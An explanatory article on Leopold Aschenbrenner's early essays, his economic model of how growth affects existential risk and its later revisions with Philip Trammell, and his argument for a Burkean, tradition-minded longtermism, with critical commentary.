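# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Early Essays on Longtermism and Progress, 2019–2021

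## Who was writing, and what the early blog contains

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born writer and investor who became widely known in June 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work people do. He had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later started a hedge fund. The fund managed $1.5 billion by the autumn of 2025, according to Goldman's *Fortune* profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...* (2025).

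Between 2019 and 2021, Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about economic growth, human survival, European politics, trade with China, and what the living owe to future generations. He was a student at Columbia University for most of that time, and then a researcher at Oxford. The main texts are an economics paper, "Existential Risk and Growth", and eight posts on his blog, For Our Posterity. The blog's name comes from the preamble to the United States Constitution, and on its front page he gives his aspiration as "to secure the blessings of liberty for our posterity". The philosopher Andreas Schmidt quotes the same clause in *The Freedom of Future People* and argues that liberals should take it seriously as a duty to later generations.

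### Longtermism and the ideas around it

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, Wolfendale describes it as "optimising our positive impact on the world through scientific philanthropy". Longtermism, which grew out of this movement, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

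The usual case for longtermism starts from the claim that future people matter morally, as people alive now do. There may also be a great many of them. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, one million more years of human history would bring 130 trillion people. What people do now can change how those lives go, or whether anyone gets to live them. Together, these claims imply that even a small improvement in the odds of a long and good future could outweigh large benefits today.

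Few people deny that future generations matter to some degree. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt start from this agreement and ask how far into the future our obligations extend, given that political debate usually considers only the near or medium term. It is much harder to show that anyone can predictably influence the world thousands of years from now, and many critics of longtermism focus on this difficulty.

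Longtermists often answer with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most effects of an action fade or become impossible to trace, but extinction is permanent, so someone who makes it less likely has changed the far future without having to forecast it in detail. Estimates of the risk are guesswork. In the comments under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner first released his paper, a reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised the paper, replied that the danger at the time was much lower, because most of Ord's figure came from developments Ord expected later in the century.

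The remaining idea, the discount rate, comes from economics. Economists who compare costs and benefits at different dates usually give less weight to the later ones. For money, the reason is uncontroversial, since people in the future will probably be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them. Pure time preference, by contrast, is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing merely because it is later. If that rate is ρ per year, a unit of wellbeing *t* years from now counts for 1/(1 + ρ)^*t* of a unit today. At 1% a year, wellbeing a century away counts for about 37% of its present value. At 500 years it counts for less than 1%, and at 1,000 years for about one part in 21,000. Because a rate that seems modest over a few decades gives the distant future almost no weight, longtermists generally want it at or near zero. In *What I've Been Reading (June 2021)*, Aschenbrenner (2021)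 applied the term outside economics, suggesting that readers think of religious texts as having "a very low discount rate", since so little else from 2,000 years ago is still so relevant.

He was close to these circles but somewhat at odds with them. In *Burkean Longtermism*, he described friends who "obsess about the future on cosmic scales" and professed strong sympathy for their view before setting out a more conservative one of his own. Speaking with the podcaster Ben Yeoh in June 2021 (*Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*), he praised effective altruism's advice to think hard about a career, which lasts some 80,000 hours. But he also called the movement, with some hedging, "a defective religion", and complained that effective altruists never stop asking whether their work is the most effective available, and so lose the commitment that good work needs.

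### From Columbia to Oxford

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia at 15, after skipping grades at school in Germany. He described those years in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He majored in mathematics, statistics and economics. He told Yeoh that he first studied economics at the end of his freshman year, in an introductory course that changed his opinions on many other subjects. He thought he had probably got more out of Columbia's core curriculum, which included classics and political philosophy, than out of any advanced mathematics course. His essays draw on both parts of this education, discussing growth models as well as Edmund Burke.

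He spent the summer of 2019 as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, where he wrote the growth paper, a formal model of whether faster economic growth makes humanity's survival more or less likely. He posted a preliminary draft on 3 September 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion board. In early comments, Max Daniel, who had helped organise the fellowship, ranked the draft among the most exciting research he had seen in years, and Trammell listed ways others might extend it.

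The paper soon reached Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the widely read blog Marginal Revolution. In his post *Existential risk and growth* (2019), Cowen reprinted the abstract, described the paper as having 44 pages of "brilliant text" and another 40 of proofs and derivations, and repeated a rumour that the author was about 17. He asked any reader who knew Aschenbrenner to have him get in touch.

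Aschenbrenner wrote to Cowen, and the two were exchanging emails, he told Yeoh, when Cowen asked whether he could come to Washington that day for a conference. It turned out to be for people who held grants from Emergent Ventures, a programme Cowen ran. Cowen said that to make things fair he would have to give Aschenbrenner a grant too, and told him to think about how he could use it. The programme was then little more than a year old. The Mercatus Center (2018), a research centre at George Mason with Cowen as its faculty director, had launched it with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation to back people with "highly scalable" ideas for improving society. Aschenbrenner used the grant to spend time in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2021. He thought the people he met through the programme, most of them on unusual career paths, were almost the most valuable thing he got from it.

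Aschenbrenner told Patel that Cowen also took him aside, called him "one of the top young economists I've ever met", and added that "you should probably not go to grad school". Aschenbrenner gave no date for the conversation. Cowen later reposted the passage without correcting it, in the Marginal Revolution post *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters*.

The advice was one reason among several. Aschenbrenner had also come to think academic economics "a bit decadent", full of 200-page empirical papers on narrow questions and theoretical models so complicated that nobody could explain their results. He preferred work that arrives, after long effort, at an intuitive mechanism, and named the growth theorist Chad Jones as someone who often manages this. He judged his own paper by that standard: it had about 100 pages of mathematics, but anyone could explain its core point in 30 seconds.

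He graduated in 2021, at 19, as valedictorian. The faculty choose the valedictorian from the students with the highest grades. Yeoh asked him, on Cowen's behalf, whether it was efficient to be valedictorian. "Probably not," Aschenbrenner answered. He suspected that he would have learned more and been more useful to others if he had spent some of that time on research, or even on blogging and tweeting.

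By June 2021 Aschenbrenner was a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University where philosophers and economists studied questions that occupy effective altruists, such as which of the world's problems matter most and how much weight the distant future deserves. Barrett and Schmidt, whose paper is a fair sample of what the institute published, examine whether longtermism clashes with political values such as justice, equality, freedom and democracy, and conclude that the clashes are less obvious than they first appear. Aschenbrenner worked on economic growth. He told Yeoh that he would spend the following year as a research fellow at Forethought, a foundation that supported the same kind of work, and that he wanted to keep thinking about the long term. He also admitted he was "pretty confused" about his career.

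### The eight posts

He began the blog during his last year at Columbia. The archive page of For Our Posterity lists these entries from the period:

- *The Risks of Stagnation* (19 October 2020): an article for the magazine *Works in Progress* that puts the argument of the growth paper into plain language.
- *Europe's Political Stupor* (23 November 2020): a complaint that Europeans gave up real political contest after 1945 and now follow America's instead.
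- *Against Netflix* (2 December 2020): a plea to talented people to watch less television.
- *The Economics of Decoupling* (15 January 2021): an analysis of America's economic dependence on China as a security weakness, and of why tariffs do so little to reduce it.
- *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)* (23 June 2021): a link to the Yeoh conversation, with a list of topics that runs from falling birth rates to the thought that AI "might be less transformative than some think".
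- *What I've Been Reading (June 2021)* (5 July 2021): notes on the Gospels, the Book of Mormon, the Cuban Missile Crisis and science fiction, among other things.
- *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* (9 July 2021): a reader's guide to the theory of long-run growth.
- *Burkean Longtermism* (26 July 2021): a conservative case for caring about the distant future, with Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, as its guide.

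In the Netflix post, Aschenbrenner argued that modern series are so good and so easy to binge that gifted people spend hours watching them when they might have written or invented something. He based this on what he had seen of fellow students and on one blogger's tweets about his own viewing, and he called for a "TV-temperance movement". He contrasted European comfort with a "certain harshness" in American life, which he traced to the Puritans and credited with great achievements.

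That contrast runs through much of the early writing. In the essay on Europe, Aschenbrenner blamed German politics for "complacency and stasis and passivity" and warned that a West in which everyone thinks alike will stop producing new political ideas. He told Yeoh that anyone with an idea in Germany immediately hears all the reasons it will fail. He called politics and national character "stagnant" as readily as economies. In his economics, stagnation has the narrower meaning of an end, or near end, to growth in technology and output per person. His broader complaint about politics and character rests largely on personal observation, and he was fairly open about this. When Yeoh asked whether his criticism of Germany extended to the rest of the eurozone, he said that it probably did but that he did not know those countries well.

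AI is a minor topic in these posts. The abstract of the 2019 paper gives it as one of three examples of catastrophic danger, alongside nuclear war and extreme climate change. In *Burkean Longtermism*, Aschenbrenner mentioned "transformative AI" as a preoccupation of his longtermist friends.

The archive has no entry for twenty months after that essay. Aschenbrenner told Patel that during this time he did economic research at Oxford and elsewhere, and that from early 2022 he worked at the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. He said he went to OpenAI after Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022. He returned to the blog on 29 March 2023 with two posts about AGI.

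## Why he held that stagnation is riskier than growth

Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety" in *The Risks of Stagnation*, his blog's extract from the *Works in Progress* article. His paper "Existential Risk and Growth" addresses the common worry that, since technology has given humanity nuclear weapons and may give it engineered plagues, perhaps the safest course is to stop growing. He argued that if growth stopped tomorrow, the missiles would still be there, and a nuclear war or some other disaster would come eventually. More growth might add to the danger for a while, but it would also make people rich enough to want to pay for safety.

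After the 2019 draft, the Global Priorities Institute published a working paper under his name in 2020. He and Philip Trammell rebuilt the model in a 2024 working paper and revised it again in December 2025. The conclusion became more qualified over these versions.

### The hazard rate and the area under the curve

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner made it depend on two quantities. One is C, the total consumption of the economy. The other is H, its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls, better locks on nuclear weapons, and laboratory containment:

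δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. In his simulation, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling consumption alone raises the hazard by about 32%, doubling safety alone lowers it by about 19%, and doubling both raises it by about 7%. He used totals rather than amounts per person because the climate responds to total emissions, and a nuclear winter would depend on the total number of warheads.

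Humanity's chance of never destroying itself is then exp(−∫δ dt), which depends only on the total area under a graph of the hazard rate δ over time. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000, and the odds keep shrinking towards zero. Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the total area finite. A period of higher risk can be worth accepting if it makes that area smaller.

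### Why richer people buy more safety

In Aschenbrenner's model, people come to want safety because they get richer. He did not assume that they become wiser or more far-sighted. They are impatient, discounting the future at a positive rate, and they ignore population growth.

The key number is γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as their consumption rises. At γ = 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar by almost two thirds. An extra year of life does not lose value this way, so the richer people are, the more consumption they will give up to stay alive. In the simulation, a person who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at about $80,000, four times as much. If consumption doubles to $40,000, the value of a year of life rises to roughly $260,000 under his formula, six and a half times as much. This ratio rises without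 limit only if γ is above 1, and most of the estimates he cited are above 1.

A planner who maximises the public's wellbeing responds by moving workers and scientists from consumption into safety. The planner keeps the hazard rate multiplied by the relative value of survival at or below 1/ε, because past that point the added danger from more consumption would outweigh the enjoyment. As people get richer, the relative value of survival rises, so the hazard rate has to fall. In the long run it falls at (γ − 1) times the growth rate of consumption, so with γ = 1.5 and 1% growth it falls by 0.5% a year.

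At first, though, few people work on safety, and the growing economy drives the hazard up. The hazard later falls, and Aschenbrenner called this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists find for pollution. The years around the peak are what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but does not yet spend enough on safety to make that unlikely. Longtermists already knew this idea, and Aschenbrenner added an economic reason for the danger to rise and then pass.

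### Growth can save humanity, or fail to

Whether the hazard ever falls depends on how ε compares with β. If ε is smaller than β, growth reduces the hazard towards zero even if the share of people in safety work stays the same.

If ε is moderately larger than β, keeping a fixed share of people in safety work leads to disaster, because every doubling of the economy raises the hazard. Survival then depends on moving people into safety work fast enough. If γ is above 1, even the impatient public does this, and the hazard follows the Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or below, the hazard settles at a positive level and a catastrophe eventually happens.

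If ε is much larger than β, humanity is doomed whatever it does. Aschenbrenner used Chad Jones's growth theory to work out how much larger it has to be. On For Our Posterity, he recommended Jones's papers as some of "the very best, and most beautiful, economic theory on long-run growth". In Jones's theory, people produce ideas, and once someone has an idea, everyone can use it. But ideas get harder to find, so growth lasts only if the number of people looking for them keeps rising. In the long run, output per person grows at a rate of n·αλ/(1 − φ), where n is population growth, α is how much ideas add to output, λ is how well research productivity holds up as more people do research at once, and φ is how much past discoveries help with new ones.

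A growing population also enlarges the economy, which adds (ε − β)n to the growth rate of the hazard. If nearly everybody works on safety, better safety technology subtracts β·n·αλ/(1 − φ). The hazard rises regardless when the addition is larger than the subtraction, that is, when

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ).

Stopping population growth would leave the hazard at its current level, because safety technology would stop improving. If the model is right, falling birth rates would be bad for the same reason.

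Aschenbrenner cited estimates of αλ/(1 − φ) between 0.5 and 2. His own illustrative values put the left side of the condition at one third, below that range, so survival is possible. With ε at 0.75 and β at 0.4, the left side would be 0.875, and humanity would be doomed if the lower estimates are right. He found this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside because, he argued, nothing anyone did would make a difference.

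His evidence that ε exceeds β at all is thin. Over the past century, the economy and man-made danger both grew many times over, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If safety goods reduced danger more strongly than economic growth increased it, the danger should have fallen. He admitted that he found no good data on safety spending.

### What the 2019 simulation found

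Aschenbrenner simulated the case in which ε is moderately larger than β, with γ at 1.5, pure time preference at 2% and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. In the 2019 draft, this gives humanity about a 19.3% chance of long-term survival. He then raised population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years, as a stand-in for anything that permanently enlarges the economy. The hazard rose faster at first, but people grew richer and moved into safety work sooner, so the hazard also began to fall sooner. The chance of long-term survival rose to 20.8%. The reduction in cumulative hazard is equal to about 75 years at today's rate.

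He warned that these figures were illustrative, "not meant to be a formal calibration in any sense". Because the hump takes hundreds of years to pass, someone watching the accelerated world, even centuries later, would see only that faster growth had brought more danger. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this makes the prediction very hard to test.

A temporary boom lowers the chance of long-run survival. When Aschenbrenner set population growth in his model at 2% for 40 years and then at zero for 40, the economy ended up where it would have been without the boom. People were no more willing to pay for safety in the long run, but they had lived through a riskier period, and the chance of long-run survival fell by 0.17 percentage points. A temporary slump followed by a full recovery raised it. He warns in the draft's abstract that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future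 of humanity", but in his results this holds only when the economy never fully recovers.

### Wealth against patience

Longtermists often try to persuade people to care more about the future, which in economic terms means lowering their pure time preference. Aschenbrenner asked how much growth would have the same effect. When people are already fairly well off, doubling their consumption multiplies their concern for safety by about 2^(γ−1), and halving their time preference doubles it. With γ = 2, doubling consumption therefore has the same effect as cutting time preference from 2% to 1%. The equivalent cut is to about 1.4% with γ = 1.5, and only to 1.87% with γ = 1.1.

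In the magazine article, which Thingfinder (2020) quotes at length, he concluded from this that perhaps the best way to reduce existential risk is to relieve poverty, so that more people are well off enough to care about safety. He also warned longtermists that their campaign might backfire, because an impatient public that hears a lot about catastrophe could choose slower growth, which would protect people alive now at the expense of later generations. He blamed excessive caution at the US Food and Drug Administration for America's failure to detect the coronavirus in February 2020, and ended by urging those concerned about posterity to "choose growth".

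The comparison is useful, but it leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve. At 2% growth, consumption takes about 35 years to double, and nobody knows what it would take to halve a whole society's impatience. The article is also in some tension with the model. Aschenbrenner worried about "ever-more safety bureaucracy", yet in his model the share of workers who make consumption goods shrinks towards zero as nearly everyone moves into safety work. He can reply that much real regulation costs a lot and prevents little, but that is a claim about particular institutions, which the model does not address.

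*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives more weight to the other side of this literature, suggesting that if richer societies are right to care more about safety, safety may now deserve more attention than faster growth. It explains Aschenbrenner's exception clearly: a society that gets rich quickly faces bigger risks each year, but for fewer years.

### Where the argument is weak

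The hump in Aschenbrenner's curve appears when a planner allocates the world's resources in the way an impatient public would consider best. No such planner exists, and because safety from extinction benefits every country, each has reason to leave the cost to others. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this in the draft and wrote that the curve was not meant to predict what any particular country would do. He defended it as a rough guide to what good institutions would aim for, and as a limit on how much safety a democracy could buy while its voters remain impatient.

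This answers the problem of countries that spend too little, but it does less to address rivalry. A planner for the whole world would never have built nuclear arsenals. States build them because they fear other states, and a richer state can afford more of them. If the danger comes from an arms race, wealth may make everyone want safety more without making it any safer to disarm first. One possible reply is that short time horizons limit spending on safety more than national borders do. If a large country valued foreigners' lives as highly as its own citizens', it might pay ten times as much for safety, whereas full concern for future generations would multiply the sum far more. But concern for the far future also raises the stakes of a contest over who will shape it, so it could make rivals more willing to take risks.

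Safety may also depend more on time than on money. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to prepare. The commenter also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people. In Aschenbrenner's model, slower growth doesn't provide this extra time because it slows safety research as well. But he got that result by giving both kinds of research the same production function, because he had no reason to think they differed. Wei Dai's and Yudkowsky's arguments are reasons to think they do.

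Another weakness is that the exponents ε and β need not stay constant for centuries. Future safety technology might work far better than today's, or people might switch to goods that carry less danger. A world that looks doomed by its present numbers could then turn out to be safe, or the reverse. The real hazard will depend on which technologies arrive, and in what order, and two fixed exponents cannot capture that. The more modest point that richer people have reason to spend more on staying alive still holds under most changes to the formula.

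In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter asked whether it might be better to stop growing if risk is low today but would peak very high. Aschenbrenner's formula gives a clear answer only for someone who cares about the very long run. In his simulation, the frozen world is safer at first, because its hazard stays at 0.1% while the growing world's hazard rises, but it falls behind within about 1,650 years. If today's hazard were 0.01%, a frozen world would have a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. Someone who gives little weight to what happens after that could reasonably prefer it.

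In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for working to reduce it, because a humanity that survives this century's dangers would soon face the next century's. The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will pass. According to a forum summary of the paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for that hope but finds it unconvincing. He objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. People who grow tired of consuming more would have no particular reason to hold back dangerous inventions.

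### The rebuilt case

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend directly on technology, and wrote that they believed the new model withstood Thorstad's criticism. They also distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from technologies that already exist, such as stockpiled warheads, and builds up for as long as people live with them. Transition risk comes from developing something new, for example through an experiment that might go wrong.

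If state risk is the only risk, faster growth reduces the danger at every level of technology. Technology passes through each level once as it advances, and the risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. Speeding up therefore lowers the total risk if it was finite, and does no harm if it was infinite, because humanity was doomed anyway. Stagnation means staying at one level permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

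The argument's weak point is that something has to make the later levels of technology safe. To fill this gap, they brought back the planner, who gives up some of society's potential consumption to lower the hazard. Their new illustration also starts from a hazard of 0.1% today, but it puts long-run survival at about 65%, compared with 19.3% in the 2019 draft. The two figures are so far apart that neither is good evidence about the real world. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years instead of centuries, partly because they chose the parameters to make a clear graph. A sudden jump of ten years' worth of technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the same illustration, slow growth can be as fatal as none. If technology grew only as the fourth power of time, it would never stop growing, but its percentage growth rate would keep falling and a catastrophe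 would be certain.

They also gave an example in which acceleration is disastrous because safety improves over time at a rate that faster technology doesn't change. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster than a certain rate, the total risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. The example formalizes the worry about time and money, which is correct under these assumptions.

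Transition risk weakens the case further. Whether faster development is harmful depends on ζ, which measures how the yearly hazard responds to the speed of development. At ζ = 1, going twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. At ζ = 2, it quadruples the risk per year, so the total doubles. A good planner can soften this by tightening safety rules when progress speeds up, especially where one safeguard covers many experiments, as wastewater monitoring does for new pathogens. But if transition risk is the only risk, stopping development altogether is safest, so the claim that stagnation is dangerous depends on the dangers that already exist.

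The two authors cautioned that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways wealth makes the world safe in their model. They also granted that bad enough policy could reverse the link between growth and survival, and noted that other researchers think present policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes such a case, in which faster growth raises the extinction hazard in a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to mitigate existential risk.

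By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner were asking which growth rate minimizes total risk. They concluded that it is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate, faster development both raises consumption and lowers risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, they explain that growth above this rate can do harm when doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the risk per year. The safest rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

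Suppose a society is advancing to a given level of technology, state risk is constant, and yearly transition risk rises with the square of the speed. The safest speed is then the one that makes the two yearly risks equal. Going half or twice as fast raises the total risk of getting there by a quarter. If state risk were four times as large, the safest speed would double, and if there were no state risk, it would be zero. 2PM nonetheless concluded from the paper that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", which is closer to the 2020 magazine article than to the view Trammell and Aschenbrenner had reached by then.

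## Burkean longtermism: the argument and its difficulties

In Aschenbrenner's growth model, impatient people pay for safety to protect themselves, and later generations benefit as a side effect. In *Burkean Longtermism*, posted on 26 July 2021, he explained why he thought people should care about later generations directly. He wrote it partly for longtermists. He found their project "steeped in progressive sensibilities" and thought it would do better if it also took conservative ones seriously.

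### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke (1729–1797) was an Irish-born politician who sat in the British House of Commons for almost thirty years. He supported the American Revolution because he thought the colonists were defending rights they had inherited as British subjects. But he opposed the French Revolution, and in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) he accused the French of acting as if they "had everything to begin anew".

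Burke compared English liberties to an entailed estate, which the holder could live on but not sell away from the heirs. Each generation may use and improve its institutions but must hand them on.

Philosophers such as Locke and Rousseau had described society as a contract. Burke did too, but he argued that because science, art and virtue take many generations to build, the contract must join the living with "those who are dead, and those who are to be born". He also thought that God sanctioned the contract. Aschenbrenner opened his essay with this passage, but his argument does not rely on the theology. He had grown up in a secular household, and in his reading notes three weeks before the essay he had called religion "probably the most important force I understand the least".

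### The seven propositions as one argument

Aschenbrenner preferred to base longtermism on what we will pass on to our descendants, rather than on the usual argument that people matter equally whenever they live. His great-grandmother, born in Germany in 1934, saw the firebombing of Dresden and told him about the hunger after the war and her father's ten years as a prisoner in Siberia. Her stories made the span of four generations real to him, and he wondered what his own great-grandchildren would live through.

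Aschenbrenner thought that someone with this sense of time would also value what earlier generations handed down. He called for a strong presumption in favour of inherited habits and institutions, because "Tradition is smarter than you." Burke held the same view because he thought each person's stock of reason is small and people do better to draw on the "bank and capital of nations and of ages".

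Burkean longtermism therefore implies humility about reason. Earlier generations were certain of many things that turned out to be false, and ours will probably do no better. Aschenbrenner quoted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wrote in a 1919 defence of free speech that "time has upset many fighting faiths". If no generation can trust its own conclusions, each should rely on error correction, the ways a society finds and fixes its mistakes, such as competition, experiment and free debate.

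This makes grand plans for the distant future suspect. Aschenbrenner suggested that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have concluded that it was best to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. If eternal salvation was at stake, any war would have seemed justified. He expected future generations to see today's plans as we now see that one.

People should look to history instead. They should prize what has done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guard against what has always done harm, such as wars, plagues and tyranny. They should also remember that civilization is fragile and could easily give way to barbarism, which is why he cared so much about keeping what already works.

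It is less clear how far into the future a concern based on descent can reach. If people cared half as much about each new generation as about the one before, they would in effect discount wellbeing at about 2.3% a year, taking a generation as 30 years. Their descendants 300 years from now would count for about a thousandth as much as their children do. Aschenbrenner did not say whether concern should fade like this. He could reply that family lines mix, so anyone who cares about their own descendants a thousand years ahead has to care about nearly everybody. This would bring him close to the impartial concern he wanted to avoid.

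### What he thought deserved more attention

Growth came first, but he was less concerned with whether it ran at 2% or 2.1% than with whether it continued at all. He had explained why to Yeoh a month earlier. A century of growth at 1% instead of 2% delays the future (by about 50 years, the time it takes to catch up at 2%), and that loss is tiny compared with extinction. He was more worried that growth might stop altogether, as in the Dark Ages. He considered this realistic, partly because comfortable people have less reason to struggle out of stagnation.

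He also listed pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, though he thought a Burkean should focus on them less than his longtermist friends did. He included authoritarian China because totalitarianism had twice come close to taking over the world in the twentieth century, under the Nazis and under Stalin.

Falling birth rates worried Aschenbrenner for two reasons. His growth model implied that fewer people would produce fewer ideas, and he feared that an ageing, childless society would stop caring about the distant future. He wondered whether people should be more concerned about the growing number of childless world leaders. He offered no evidence that childless people care less about posterity. He had also told Yeoh that many effective altruists did not want children, which is awkward for his argument because some of them are among the people most preoccupied with the far future.

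He told Yeoh he thought the decline would be hard to reverse, because people who grow up in small families tend to want small families themselves, and low birth rates become part of the culture. He also described a result from a Chad Jones paper that if a government waits too long to encourage births, the remaining population may be so small that further growth is no longer worthwhile and the best policy is to let the decline continue. He suggested handing parents a $50,000 cheque as they leave the delivery room, but doubted that money would be enough. Having children demands large sacrifices, and he thought people would make them only for "a higher calling".

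This led Aschenbrenner to suggest to Yeoh that the real answer might be a religious revival: "Maybe we all need to become Mormons." Mormons believe that families stay together after death, which gives them a religious reason to have children. In his reading notes, he described them as "especially longtermist" and pointed to their interest in genealogy. But he also told Yeoh that Mormon birth rates were falling, which suggests that even a strong doctrine of the family may not be enough to keep birth rates up in modern life.

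His last priority was religious liberty. In America, he wrote, religious groups can live in "parallel societies" and try truly different ways of life, whereas even liberal European states try to prevent this, for example by requiring all children to attend secular public schools. Religious liberty is his best answer to the tension between respecting tradition and wanting experiment, because a country can leave many groups free to follow their own traditions, and everyone can learn from how they fare. This answer works less well for children who had no say in the experiment, and he did not discuss them.

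### Cowen's version, and the standard one

Aschenbrenner called Tyler Cowen's attachment to growth and human rights perhaps the "canonical example" of Burkean longtermism. Cowen set out this view in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* and summarised it in a 2019 essay for the online debate magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting absolute human rights, because life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone and small differences in growth compound. Two extra percentage points of growth a year make incomes three times as high after about 55 years as they would otherwise be. Since nobody can plan a specific benefit for people 80 years from now, he thought the best way to help them was to invest in good institutions, norms and rules.

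The two men agree on institutions, humility, and the value of ordinary morality, but disagree about how long humanity is likely to last. Cowen had suggested about 700 years, reasoning that nuclear weapons will eventually become so cheap that somebody uses them to destroy civilization. Aschenbrenner objected to Yeoh that growth might be harmful in such a world, because the progress that makes people richer also makes the weapons cheaper. Slower growth might give humanity 1,500 years instead of 700. He thought it more plausible that safety technology could contain the danger, perhaps with radiation monitors on every street corner.

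An anonymous blogger, Applied Divinity Studies, had raised the related objection that even a small chance of a very long future dominates the calculation. If humanity has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting a million, the unlikely case accounts for about nine tenths of the expected years. Cowen quoted this objection in *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution. In his reading notes, Aschenbrenner called it a good point and asked why Cowen did not therefore give existential risk more priority.

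Cowen gave a partial reply in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Wiblin asked why Cowen focused on raising the growth rate instead of making sure it never fell to zero. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" already covered this, and that growth and stability usually go together, since a society that stays poor is liable to be conquered. He had cut much of the material on existential risk from earlier drafts because other writers had covered it.

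Cowen is also an odd choice of model Burkean because he told Wiblin that people should not discount wellbeing across time, just as they do not discount it across space. Aschenbrenner set aside almost exactly this principle in his first proposition, that we should value people equally "regardless of place and time". He also borrowed from the standard longtermists when it suited him. The idea that a 1% chance outweighs everything else is the kind of conclusion from pure reason that he tells people to distrust in his third proposition.

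Aschenbrenner may have cared more about motivating people to act for the distant future than about proving that they should. In his reading notes he copied a passage in which Cowen says that abstract reasoning rarely moves people to do so, and that they need something closer to faith. Family memory and religion can supply that, even for someone who accepts the standard argument for longtermism. On this reading, Burkean longtermism is mostly advice about how to hold a belief in the far future and act on it, and is less of an alternative to the standard argument than Aschenbrenner implied.

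### Europe as a test of error correction

Eight months earlier, in *Europe's Political Stupor*, Aschenbrenner had applied the idea of error correction to a whole civilization. To show how closely Europeans followed American politics, he noted that Barack Obama drew more than 200,000 people in Berlin in 2008, when no German politician could have hoped for 10,000. Europeans also took their views from American newspapers, universities and celebrities, which he thought the American left dominated. If every Western country gets its opinions from the same place, none of them tries anything different, and nobody finds out what works better. He also pointed out to the left that European social democracy, which American progressives admire, developed independently of America.

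His main evidence was the response to the coronavirus. He wrote that in early 2020 the Western elite agreed that travel bans were bad, that masks did not work and that nobody could contain a pandemic. South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam and China ignored this advice and contained the virus. Western governments changed course only after it had spread widely.

His comparison has held up well for South Korea and Taiwan. Both had large waves in 2022, but most of their people were vaccinated by then, and both ended with far fewer deaths per head than the United States. Vietnam lost tens of thousands of people in the second half of 2021, before it had vaccinated most of its population. China failed to correct its errors. The authorities in Wuhan had reprimanded doctors who gave early warnings, and the national government kept its zero-Covid policy until December 2022, then dropped it with little preparation.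 Outside estimates put the deaths that followed at more than a million.

His explanation is weaker than the comparison. Taiwan had suffered from SARS in 2003 and South Korea from MERS in 2015, and both rebuilt their defences afterwards. They had learned from their own mistakes, which supports his trust in experience but has little to do with American cultural influence. Western countries also responded differently from one another. New Zealand closed its borders and kept deaths very low, while Sweden avoided lockdowns. By June 2021 he was telling Yeoh that mRNA vaccines had ultimately beaten the pandemic, more than political measures such as social distancing. American and German companies developed those vaccines.

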